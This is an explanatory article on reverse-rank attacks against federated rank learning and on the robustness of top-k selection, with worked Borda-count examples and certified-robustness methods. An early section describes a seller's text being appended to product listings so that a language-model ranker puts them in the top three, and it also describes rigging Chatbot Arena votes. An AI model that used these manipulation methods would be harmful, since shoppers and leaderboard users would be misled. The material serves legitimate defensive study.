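# Reverse-rank attacks and the manipulation of top-k selection

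## Scores, rankings and what an attacker can change

Top-k selection scores every candidate in a list, sorts them by score and keeps the best k. Search engines use it to fill a results page, recommender systems use it to decide which products a shopper sees, and some machine-learning systems use it to decide which parts of a neural network to keep. Anyone who controls a few of the scores, or a few of the votes behind them, may be able to change which candidates are selected. In a reverse-rank attack, malicious participants try to do this by all submitting the honest ranking in reverse order. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) defined the attack in *FRL* for federated rank learning (FRL), a system in which many devices vote on which connections of a neural network to keep.

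Suppose five candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Score | Rank | Gap to the next candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 84 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 78 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 76 | 4 | 24 |
| E | 52 | 5 | – |

A candidate's score is the number it receives, and its rank is its position after sorting, counted from the top. With k = 3, the system keeps A, B and C. The boundary is between C, the last candidate in, and D, the first one out. The boundary gap is the difference between their scores, here 2 points. With k = 4, the boundary is between D and E, and the gap is 24 points. C leads D and D leads E by one rank each, so the ranks alone do not show that only C's lead is fragile.

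Threshold selection keeps every candidate above a fixed score. With the threshold at 77, it keeps A, B and C, the same three as top-k selection. If D's score then rises to 79, threshold selection keeps all four candidates, but top-k selection still keeps only three, so D displaces C even though C's score hasn't changed. An attacker can therefore remove a candidate from the top k by raising another candidate's score above it. However, the attacker is less certain what score is needed, because the boundary in top-k selection depends on the other candidates' scores each time, whereas a threshold is fixed and an attacker might need to learn it only once.

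### Inputs, votes and self-reported scores

How D gets to 79 depends on what the attacker controls. The attacker may control the material that the scorer reads, as online sellers do now that language models rank products using text the sellers wrote. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who can rewrite or extend one listing but can't change the other listings, the shopper's query or the ranking model. The attack succeeds when the listing enters the top k. In the tests, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, ranked about ten products or web pages at a time, while an automatic procedure revised the added text up to five times in search of first place. One car-engine hose rose from tenth place to first. Across queries, the target made the top three 16.5% of the time without an attack, 47.0% with an appended chain of reasoning that ended in the target, and 66.7% with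 appended testimonials.

Other attackers manipulate the votes rather than the candidates. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Voting only in contests that include a favoured model would be slow, since the site had over 190 models and any given one appeared in about 1% of new contests. But under the site's rating method, a vote between two other models can also change the favoured model's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) exploited this effect. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, adding a few hundred rigged votes was enough to improve a model's position.

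Some systems rely on candidates to report their own scores, so an attacker can lie. In federated learning, where a server trains one model on many devices that keep their data, the server often has to choose which devices take part. In *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2025), the server draws ten devices at random and then adds up to five more, one at a time. Each remaining device calculates how far the group's mix of data would be from a target mix if it joined, and the server adds the device with the smallest distance. The server does not see the individual device's data behind that number, so a device that falsely reported a distance of zero would rank first.

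The distinction between lying about a score and changing the thing scored is not always clear. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a rule that favours devices whose changes to the model are small. A malicious device can keep its harmful change small by training at a very low learning rate, and so gain preference over honest devices without reporting any false numbers.

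These attackers differ in whose scores they can change. The seller can raise one listing, and only by getting the ranking model to score it higher. A device that reports its own score can place itself almost anywhere in the ranking, but it cannot change any other score. A voter can affect every candidate on the ballot, raising D and lowering C at the same time, though each ballot has limited weight. The attacks on FRL use votes.

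### Adding up rankings

A vote in FRL is a complete ranking, and the organiser combines the votes using the Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives the worst of n candidates 1 point, the next worst 2, and so on up to n for the best. The organiser adds up the points, and the candidates with the highest totals win. A high number is therefore good here, whereas in the list of scores above, rank 1 was the top. With five candidates, every voter hands out exactly 15 points, so nobody can give one candidate more points without giving another fewer.

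Here three voters rank five candidates, first with an honest ballot from voter 3 and then with an altered one:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3, honest | Total | Voter 3, altered | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With k = 3, the honest ballots select A, B and C. If voter 3 instead ranks D first and C last, D replaces C, even though both other voters rank C in their top three and neither ranks D there.

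Three FRL papers call their rule "majority voting": *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) and the paper by Mozaffari and colleagues. In all three, however, the server adds up each connection's places in the clients' rankings and does not count a majority. Chen and colleagues give an example with two clients (the participating devices) and six network connections, numbered 0 to 5, of which the server keeps three. Both clients have connections 3 and 5 in their top three. One client's third choice is connection 1 and the other's is connection 4, so a count of supporters would tie. The server keeps connection 1 because its sum is 6, while connection 4's is 5.

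As the FRL papers also stress, each client has only one vote, but that vote is a full ranking, and the client decides how to spread the points.

Mozaffari and colleagues do use a true majority count in their proof of robustness, a simpler rule under which the server keeps a connection if more than half of the clients selected it. They argue that the resulting bound on failure also holds for the summed vote. That step calls for caution, because in the three-voter table a single hostile ballot removes C under the sum but could not have done so under the majority count.

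Work outside FRL still uses the method's ordinary name, Borda, as in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* (2024), which is about combining private rankings held by many clients. Some FRL papers call the totals "reputation" and others "importance score"; "rank total" is plainer. Some of the papers number places from 0 and some from 1, which doesn't affect the outcome because it shifts every candidate's total by the same amount.

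### Federated learning and poisoning

Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. A central server sends the current model to a group of clients, such as phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the next round begins. In the experiments of Mozaffari and colleagues, the server drew 25 clients per round from a pool of 1,000 or 3,400 and ran 2,000 rounds. Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot directly check that an update came from honest training. An adversary who controls some of the clients can send harmful updates through them, which is called poisoning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, makes the usual distinction between targeted poisoning, which makes the model fail on particular inputs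 while it works normally on the rest, and untargeted poisoning, which lowers its overall performance. The reverse-rank attack is untargeted.

In data poisoning, a malicious client tampers with its training data, for instance by swapping labels, so that training produces a bad update. In model poisoning, it tampers with the update directly. The difference is similar to that between changing a candidate's input and altering a vote. Model poisoning seems to be the stronger attack. *XFED* (2026), which presents a model-poisoning attack, describes data poisoning as only minimally effective at lowering a shared model's accuracy.

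If the server averages the updates, one malicious client can be enough to ruin the model, because nothing limits the size of its update. The common remedy is a robust aggregation rule, which drops or down-weights suspicious updates before the server combines the rest. FRL instead limits the damage by having clients send rankings, which have no magnitude for an attacker to increase.

### Names that look alike

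The term "reverse-rank attack" refers to an attack on FRL. The peer-reviewed paper on FRL is Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Every Vote Counts* (2023). The 2021 paper presented the attack as the worst case the system could face but gave it no short name. Gong and colleagues named it "reverse-rank" in 2025. In the three-voter example, voter 3 would carry out the attack by giving E 5 points, D 4, C 3, B 2 and A 1. The totals for A to E would move closer together, to 10, 11, 9, 8 and 7, but A, B and C would still be selected.

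"Rank reversal", which is different from a reverse-rank attack, is a term from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for ranking options on several criteria. It usually means that the order of two options changes when somebody adds or removes a third. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace its systematic study to work by Belton and Gear on the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. In its original form, that method rescales the weights to add up to one across all options, so adding an option changes the existing weights. In one of the paper's illustrations, A leads B by 0.60 to 0.40, but after a clearly inferior option C joins with a weight of 0.05, A trails B by 0.45 to 0.50.

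Mazurek and Calvo add a kind of rank reversal in which the set of options stays the same. Astronaut test subjects had compared features for NASA's planned lunar Gateway station in pairs, and the analysts had to pick a number to stand for "more important". In a subset of six features, a table and trash removal swap places in the ranking when that number is 6 instead of 2. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, use the term more narrowly, for final weights that put one option above a second even though the direct comparison favored the second.

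None of this involves an attacker, but the Borda count is also prone to rank reversal. Adding candidates can change which of two front-runners wins, and someone free to nominate candidates could exploit that. FRL prevents this because its candidates are the network's connections, which stay the same in every round.

*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), published in the same year as FRL, targets recommender systems whose algorithm and historical data the attacker does not know. The attacker first uses the website as an ordinary visitor would and records its recommendations. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on these records to estimate which items the site treats as similar, and uses it to work out which changes would best promote a chosen item or make the recommendations worse in general. Fake users make those changes by clicking on or rating items. "Reverse" apparently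 refers to reverse engineering, and the attack does not involve submitting a reversed ranking.

An "edge" in FRL is a connection between two neurons in a neural network. Clients rank these connections, and Gong and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write about vulnerable edges. Elsewhere in computing, "edge" often refers to phones, sensors and small servers at the outskirts of a computer network, which may well be clients in federated learning.

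## When a small change in scores changes the selected set

An attacker who can move scores only slightly may still change a selection if the boundary gap is small. For example, suppose a system keeps the top three of five candidates, A to E, with scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60. The boundary is between C and D, and the boundary gap is 0.01.

### How large the gap has to be

Suppose every score can move by up to ε in either direction. The gap between C and D shrinks most when C falls by ε and D rises by ε, which reduces it by 2ε. Every other pair of a selected and a rejected candidate starts at least as far apart, because C has the lowest selected score and D has the highest rejected score. If the boundary gap exceeds 2ε, the system therefore keeps the same three candidates however the scores move. If the gap is smaller than 2ε, lowering C by ε and raising D by ε swaps them. If it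 is exactly 2ε, D can tie with C but not pass it, and the outcome of a tie depends on the system's tie-breaking rule.

In the example, the selected set stays the same as long as every score moves by less than 0.005. With k = 4, the gap for the same scores is 0.19 and the tolerance is 0.095, nineteen times as large. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) proves the condition for any k and traces it to work from the 1950s on comparing quantities known only to within a fixed margin.

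An attacker who can change only one candidate's score has to cover the whole gap with that change, by raising D or lowering C by more than 0.01. Candidates further from the boundary need larger changes. E must gain 0.20 to pass C, the last candidate selected, and A must lose 0.12 to fall behind D, the first one excluded.

Some analyses instead limit the combined size of all the changes, measured as a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If the attacker lowers C by a and raises D by b, then a + b has to reach the gap of 0.01. The combined size, √(a² + b²), is smallest when each change is half the gap, and it then equals the gap divided by √2.

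| What the attacker may change | What it takes to close the gap | With a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, each by up to ε | ε = gap / 2 | 0.005 |
| One score | the whole gap | 0.01 |
| Any scores, within a total Euclidean distance | gap / √2 | 0.0071 |

For a single swap, the first and last rows describe the same attack in different units, but they differ when the attacker wants several swaps. If two candidates at 0.80 were selected and two at 0.79 were not, a per-score limit of just over 0.005 would still be enough to exchange both pairs, because the limit applies to each score separately. The Euclidean size of the change would rise from 0.0071 to 0.01.

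A single ballot in a Borda count can lower the score of a selected candidate and raise the score of an unselected one, as voter 3's altered ballot did in the earlier example. A malicious client in FRL can do this to many connections with one ranking, so its effect depends heavily on how many connections lie close to the boundary (the "vulnerable edges" of the later attacks).

### Rivals, shared shifts and chains of near-ties

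A fixed threshold of 0.70 keeps A, B, C and D, and raising D's score cannot remove C. Under top-3 selection, raising D's score by slightly more than 0.01 moves D above C and removes C from the selected set.

Top-k selection is still more robust than a threshold when all the scores move together. If every score drops by 0.15, only A still clears the threshold of 0.70, but the top three are still A, B and C. As Zhou and colleagues state, one candidate overtakes another only if the difference between the changes in their scores exceeds the gap between them, so any shift they share cancels out. The 2ε condition does not account for this, so it is too pessimistic for errors that push all the scores the same way. Multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves the comparison between the gap and 2ε because it scales both equally, but converting scores to probabilities with softmax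 does not preserve it. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio of the gap to 2ε is 1.25 on the original scores and 2.59 after the conversion, so the gap should be measured on the numbers the system actually sorts.

*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic caption graders by editing images and captions in ways that human judges nearly always considered harmless, such as flipping a picture or moving an object within it. The scores shifted by about 6–9% on average. Two captioning systems only 0.7% apart changed order in up to about 37% of cases, so the order held in most cases even though the typical shift was around ten times the gap. Shared shifts probably help explain this, since a rise that both systems share cannot reorder them. Flipping pictures upside down, for example, raised the scores from all five graders.

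Near-ties can also let a candidate climb several places at once. Suppose the system keeps two candidates and ε is 0.03, so any two candidates less than 0.06 apart can change order. D is in fourth place, 0.05 behind B in second. If D rises from 0.79 to 0.82 and B falls from 0.84 to 0.81, D takes second place, passing C even though C's score has not changed. In a search over thousands of documents, hundreds of candidates may fall within 2ε of the boundary, and any of them might be selected.

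Zhou and colleagues describe this as a chain of near-ties that carries up a candidate from far below. But according to the paper's proof, although a candidate can start far down in rank, its score must start within 2ε of the score of the one it displaces. If ε is 0.04, B is 0.04 ahead of C, and A is 0.07 ahead of B, then C can overtake B and B can overtake A, but C cannot overtake A, which is 0.11 ahead of it. A longer climb takes repeated changes that build on one another.

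### Gaps in real systems

Zhou and colleagues measured such gaps under quantization, which shrinks a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. The rounding slightly changes every score, even without an attacker. They ran models at full precision and again with 4-bit weights. For each input, they took the largest change in any score as ε and divided the gap between the top two scores by 2ε. A ratio of at least 1 guarantees that the top result stays first.

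For classification, where a model picks one label from a fixed list, the median ratio was 5.73, and 85.8% of inputs were above 1. For retrieval, where a model ranks documents or images by similarity to a query, the median was 0.081, and 3.5% of queries were above 1. The typical search result had about a twelfth of the lead that the guarantee requires. One image model changed its top answer for 6.2% of inputs when used as a classifier and for 45.5% of queries when used for search. The paper attributes the difference to training. A classifier learns to score every wrong label below the right one, whereas a retrieval model compares each correct document with only a sample of wrong ones, so its training does not ensure a clear gap between the best match and the second best.

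That is the gap at first place. A system that keeps the top k depends on gaps further down, and the paper reports those for the classifiers:

| k | Boundary gap divided by 2ε (median) | Inputs whose top-k set stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4–5.4 | 94–97% |
| 2 | 0.19–0.46 | 62–81% |
| 5 | 0.08–0.12 | 28–47% |

The ranges cover three models. Even where training has made the first gap wide, the gaps below it are about ten times smaller, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the top-k condition has no practical use as a guarantee for ranked retrieval. Their retrieval results support this conclusion. When they quantized two versions of CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, the set of five best images stayed the same for 11.7% of queries in one version and 2.5% in the other.

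A gap below 2ε means that the selection can change, but rounding errors aren't directed at changing it. Among text queries with a ratio between 0.2 and 0.5, only 1.9% got a new top result, and between 0.5 and 1 almost none did. If errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the paper's formula gives a single rival at half the critical distance a one-in-eight chance of overtaking. An attacker who could move both scores by ε would succeed every time. The ratios are therefore a better guide to security than the observed rates of change.

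The effect on quality also depends on what changes the scores. In the larger CLIP model, quantization changed 24.6% of the top results, but the share of queries with the correct image in first place fell by only 1.3% in relative terms, because nearly as many queries gained the correct image as lost it. An attacker would not improve the results of other queries to offset the losses.

The gap can still help identify results that quantization may have changed. Zhou and colleagues measured how far quantization shifted the differences between scores on sample inputs, then trusted a quantized result only if its gap was larger than nearly all of those shifts. At a permitted error rate of 10%, the check accepted 85.2% of classification inputs and 11.3% of text queries, and the result had not changed for any accepted query. But the guarantee depends on later inputs resembling the sample, and an attacker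 can choose inputs that don't.

### Returning extra candidates when the boundary is close

If C and D are practically tied, a system could return both. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called the inflated top-k. The paper considers an algorithm that turns a dataset, such as a collection of film ratings, into scores. It addresses the problem that removing one person's data can change the resulting list even when the scores hardly move.

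The operator chooses a tolerance ε, measured as the Euclidean distance between two complete sets of scores. A candidate goes on the list if some set of scores less than ε from the actual one would put that candidate in the top k with a margin of at least ε/√2 over the score in place k+1. The ordinary top k always qualify. The first k − 1 candidates are safe, so the operator only needs to check the contest for place k.

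With ε = 0.02 in the running example, the required margin is about 0.014. The boundary gap is only 0.01, so the method returns A, B, C and D. With ε = 0.01, the required margin is about 0.007, which is less than the gap, so the method returns only A, B and C.

The method guarantees that any two sets of scores less than ε apart produce lists with at least k candidates in common. This holds however the data arose and however many candidates there are. Liang and colleagues also prove that whenever their method returns more than k candidates, so must any other rule that meets the same guarantee, treats all candidates alike and always includes the ordinary top k.

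The list has exactly k entries whenever the boundary gap is at least ε/√2. This is half the gap of √2 × ε needed to keep an ordinary top-k set fixed against a Euclidean change of ε. A smaller gap is enough here because the list does not have to stay fixed. If the gap is ε, for example, a change within the tolerance can put D ahead of C, but only narrowly, so the new list has more than k entries and still includes C. The old and new lists differ but have k candidates in common.

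The experiments tested the method on the Netflix Prize data, in which about 480,000 customers rated 17,770 films from one to five stars. Each of the 100 trials drew 1,000 customers at random, scored each film by a slightly adjusted average rating, and then recomputed the list with each customer left out in turn. The value of ε was 0.01.

| k | Removals that changed the ordinary list | Removals that left the inflated lists with fewer than k films in common | Average length of the inflated list |
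|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.22% | 0.36% | 5.33 |
| 10 | 8.28% | 0.59% | 10.75 |
| 20 | 12.05% | 0.94% | 21.22 |
| 50 | 26.66% | 1.35% | 52.30 |
| 100 | 39.28% | 1.22% | 103.20 |

Some trials were much worse than average. In the worst trial at k = 20, 85.3% of removals changed the ordinary list, while 3.8% broke the overlap for the inflated list. For a list of films, the added stability is worth one or two extra entries.

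Any remaining failures must come from customers whose removal moved the scores by at least 0.01, because the overlap is certain for smaller changes. An attacker would try to be one of those customers. The paper's guarantee for a whole procedure allows a fraction of the data points to break the overlap, which is reasonable for data from ordinary people but much less so if someone has designed the points.

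It also concerns the removal of one data point, whereas an attacker may control many. In an election where each of n voters picks one candidate, a single voter can move the vote shares by a distance of at most √2/n, so a one-vote lead at the boundary is enough for the list to contain exactly k candidates. To cover m hostile voters, the operator would need a tolerance roughly m times as large, and the list would grow accordingly. The overlap holds for any change smaller than ε, malicious or not, but the operator has to guess in advance how large a change an attacker can make.

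The method stops an attacker from pushing C off the list with a small change, but it makes it easier for D to get on, which helps a seller who only wants to be seen. With ε = 0.01, D needs to gain only about 0.003 to appear as an extra entry, compared with just over 0.01 to displace C from an ordinary top three. Some systems also have no room for extra candidates. In FRL, for example, the server keeps a set number of connections.

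### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing works on the scorer instead of the list. It was first used against adversarial examples, inputs such as photographs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong label. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and counts the classifier's labels for them as votes. The defender can then use the vote shares to calculate a certified radius, a size of change below which no attack can alter the outcome. Early certificates covered only the winning label. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the first certificates for a label's place in the top k.

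They use Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes the image by a small distance, the cloud of noisy copies around the altered image largely overlaps with the cloud around the original. Most of the possible copies are about as likely as before, so the vote shares cannot have changed much, whatever classifier is casting the votes. The exact limit is simplest on a converted scale. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. A change of size R can move any label's share by at most R/σ on that scale. If the leading label has share p and the runner-up q, the leader is therefore safe up to

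R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

This is the 2ε condition again. The leader can fall by R/σ while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the radius R is half the gap between them, multiplied by σ to convert it to a distance between images.

For k above 1, a label drops out of the top k only when k others have passed it, and those others compete for the same votes. Suppose a label has 40% of the votes and three rivals have 20% each. The label can lose first place once it ties with one rival, at about 29% each, and the formula gives a radius of 0.29σ. To fall out of the top three, it has to tie with all three rivals at once, which can happen only at 25% each, so the radius grows to 0.42σ. The general equation covers such cases by considering groups of rivals. The weakest member of a group of t rivals cannot have more than 1/t of the group's combined share, and the same limit applies to the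 combined share as to a single rival's share. The radius is the largest one given by any group size from 1 to k.

The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Jia and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used cautious bounds on the shares, so each certificate holds with at least 99.9% probability. If the votes are too close to support a certificate, the procedure abstains. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, they certified that the correct label stays in first place for 46.6% of test images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%. These figures cover changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, about as much as altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range. Adding more noise allows certificates for larger changes but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

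A Euclidean limit suits faint changes across a whole picture, but it poorly suits a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore count altered pixels, however much each one changes. Instead of adding noise, the defender makes copies of the image that each keep a random subset of pixels and blank out the rest. If few pixels are altered, most copies contain none of them. On CIFAR10, a collection of 32 × 32 images, they kept 50 of the 1,024 pixels. If an attacker alters five pixels, about 22% of the copies contain at least one of them. At worst, the attacker moves all the votes from those copies from the leading label to the runner-up, so the leading label is safe if it leads by more than about 44 percentage points, or 2ε, where ε is the share of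 copies that contain an altered pixel.

For 69.2% of ImageNet test images, this method certified that the correct label would remain in the top three after five pixels were altered. The older Euclidean certificates, converted into pixel counts, did so for only 9.0%. A certificate is evidently much more useful when it limits the same quantity as the attack, in this case the number of altered pixels.

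*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from images to search. It hides random words in many copies of a document, has a language model compare each copy with rival documents, and takes a vote. It certifies that changing a limited number of words in a document outside the top K cannot move it into the top K. Unlike CertDR, an earlier certified defence for text ranking, it does not require the attacker's synonyms to be known in advance. It cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 57.4% to 16.7%, and lowered ranking quality by 1–2% on one large dataset. However, it could certify only a little over 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text.

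Other extensions cover simpler decisions. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies which text in a set best matches an image, with a radius that grows as the gap between the best match's score and the others widens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) handles inputs that mix continuous and discrete parts, such as images and text, but for a yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold, which does not depend on other candidates' scores.

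Each image certificate also covers only one label, usually the correct one, so the other labels in the top k may still change. To protect the whole set, the defender would need a certificate for every member, and the guarantee would hold only within the smallest certified radius.

The proofs give no guarantee against an attacker whose budget exceeds the certified radius. Jia and colleagues show that their Euclidean radius is the largest possible without further knowledge of the classifier, because for any larger change there is some classifier with the same vote shares that would drop the label. The classifier in use might withstand a larger change, but the certificate gives no reason to expect it. The full title of *Position* (2025) includes the claim that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, but the paper rates this worst-case approach as the best-performing way to derive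 guarantees from noise.

All of these certificates cover limited changes to an input, measured in pixels or words, and assume that the scores and votes are genuine. They don't cover a device that reports a false score or a client that submits a false ranking, because neither has altered an input. A certificate against an attack on FRL would need a budget based on the number of malicious clients and how far their rankings can move each connection's total.

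## How federated rank learning works and how the reverse-rank attack targets it

Most neural networks learn by adjusting their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each connection passes on a signal. In FRL, the weights start out random and never change. The clients and the server decide only which connections, or edges, to keep. The trained model is therefore the result of a top-k selection, and an attacker who wants to damage the model has to change that selection. *FSL* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) first called the system "federated supermask learning", and a later version of the paper renamed it. A supermask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each edge, that marks which edges of a random network to keep.

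### Finding a good network inside a random one

A network with random weights can be useful because a large network contains an enormous number of smaller ones. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) suppose that any subnetwork has a tiny chance q of having weights close enough to those of a well-trained network to be as accurate. If there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is close enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network gets wider and S grows. This is only an intuition, since subnetworks share edges and so aren't independent, but the experiments support it. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50, the researchers found a subnetwork that was smaller than a fully trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet.

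They found it with an algorithm called edge-popup, which gives every edge a score and trains the scores instead of the weights. In the forward pass of each training step, the network processes a batch of examples using only the top-scoring k% of edges in each layer. In the backward pass, the algorithm calculates how to change the scores to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error.

The backward pass runs into a problem with top-k selection. A tiny change in one score usually leaves the selected set as it was, so the loss doesn't change either, and the calculation gives no hint about which way to move the score. Edge-popup gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which ignores the selection step in the backward pass and acts as if the edge's signal grew in proportion to its score. For an edge from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

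new score = old score − α × g × z × w.

Here α is the learning rate, g is the rate at which the loss changes with v's input, z is u's output and w is the fixed weight. The product z × w is the signal the edge carries, or would carry if it were in the subnetwork. The score goes up when that signal pushes v's input in the direction that lowers the loss. Edges outside the subnetwork get updates too, so they can "pop up" into it later.

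Suppose α is 0.4 and g is −0.5, so the loss falls when v's input rises. One edge is outside the subnetwork with a score of 0.50 and would carry a signal of +0.2. Another is inside with a score of 0.55 and carries −0.3. The update raises the outside edge's score to 0.54 and lowers the inside edge's to 0.49. If the subnetwork's cutoff falls between these new scores, the outside edge replaces the inside one, and v's input rises by 0.5. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays the same.

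### One round of FRL

FRL spreads this search over many clients. The server first chooses a random seed, a 32-bit number from which every client can generate the same weights and starting scores. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them its current ranking of the edges, from least to most important.

Mozaffari and colleagues illustrate a round with six edges, numbered 0 to 5, and three clients. The server's ranking is 2, 3, 0, 5, 1, 4. Each client sorts the starting scores from lowest to highest and assigns them to the edges in the order of the server's ranking, so edge 2 gets the lowest score, 0.2, and edge 4 the highest, 1.2. The clients use the same score values in every round and change only which edge gets which value, so only the ranking carries over from one round to the next.

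Each client then runs edge-popup on its own data, sorts the edges by their new scores and returns the resulting ranking. Client 1 returns 4, 0, 2, 3, 5, 1, which moves edge 4 from the top to the bottom. The server then combines the rankings in a Borda count, here with places numbered from 0:

| Edge | Points from client 1 | Points from clients 2 and 3 | Rank total | In the top half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
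| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Yes |

With k at 50%, the server keeps edges 1, 3 and 5, so the mask for edges 0 to 5 is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry gives the current model. Sorting the edges by rank total gives the ranking 0, 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, which the server sends out in the next round. The boundary gap, between edges 4 and 5, is one point. Clients 2 and 3 gave edge 4 a total of 8 points, and neither could give it more than 5, so both must have ranked it in their top three. The server drops it because client 1 ranked it last.

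In a real network, the server does all this separately for each layer, so an edge competes only with others in its own layer. Mozaffari and colleagues' CIFAR10 network has about 5.3 million edges in 11 layers, with about 2.4 million in the largest layer. They found that keeping between 40% and 70% of the edges worked best, and settled on 50%. If the server kept every edge, the model would be the original random network.

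Without an attack, FRL is about as accurate as FedAvg, the standard federated learning method, in which the server averages the clients' updates. On CIFAR10, FRL reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for FedAvg. FRL's accuracy depends on how the random weights are chosen. It was highest when all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. A common bell-curve initialization lowered the accuracy to 82.0%, and another lowered it to 63.6%. Rankings also take up less space than weights, so each client sent and received 13.1 megabytes per round, compared with 20.1 for FedAvg.

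### Why a ranking limits an attacker

Mozaffari and colleagues give two reasons to expect FRL to resist poisoning. First, a client can choose only from a finite set of updates, the possible orderings of the edges (4! = 24 for four edges), whereas an attacker in ordinary federated learning can search a continuous range of updates for the most harmful one. Second, each client has one vote.

The limit on how far a ranking can move an edge's total probably constrains an attacker more than the number of possible rankings does. In a layer of n edges, no ranking can move an edge's total by more than n − 1 points. The number of rankings is a weaker constraint because even the smallest layer of the network used for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 288 edges, which can be ordered in more than 10^584 ways.

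An experiment in the 2023 version of the paper supports this explanation. Mozaffari and colleagues built a variant in which clients send their raw edge-popup scores and the server averages them. The variant reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR10 without an attack. When 10% of clients were malicious, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes, while FRL stayed at 79.0% under the attack designed against it. Both systems keep the random weights fixed and choose a subnetwork, so FRL's protection must come from the rankings rather than the fixed weights.

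FRL also does not need an estimate of the share of malicious clients, which some robust aggregation rules require to decide how many updates to discard.

### The reverse-rank attack

The attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on most inputs by replacing highly ranked edges with poorly ranked ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume a strong adversary. The malicious clients have ordinary data like that of the honest clients, know the whole algorithm and its settings, and can work together. They don't need to see the honest clients' rankings, because they can estimate them:

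1. Each malicious client generates the weights and starting scores from the seed and arranges the scores in the order of the server's current ranking, as an honest client would.
2. It runs edge-popup on its own data, without tampering, and ranks the edges.
3. The malicious clients add up their rankings in the same way as the server. The result is their estimate of the honest joint ranking.
4. They reverse this ranking within each layer, and all of them submit the reversed version.

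The reversal has to happen within layers because the server never compares edges from different layers.

The quality of the attack depends on the estimate in the third step. In their experiments, Mozaffari and colleagues computed this estimate from 25 malicious clients drawn at random in every round. The server also selects 25 clients per round, but with a malicious share of 20%, only about five of them would be malicious on average. The adversary therefore used data from far more malicious clients than would typically vote in a round. If the attack did less damage than feared, a poor estimate was probably not the reason.

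Suppose a malicious fourth client joins the six-edge example, estimates the honest ranking exactly, and submits a reversed ballot.

| Edge | Honest total | Points from the reversed ballot | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The totals now range from 7 to 12 instead of 2 to 12, but edges 1 and 3 are still on top, and edges 4 and 5 are tied for the last selected place. A quarter of the votes was only just enough to close the one-point gap between them. Edges 4 and 5 are adjacent in the honest ranking and therefore also in the reversed one, so the malicious ballot gives edge 4 only one more point than edge 5. Most of its points go to edges 0 and 2, which stay far below the boundary.

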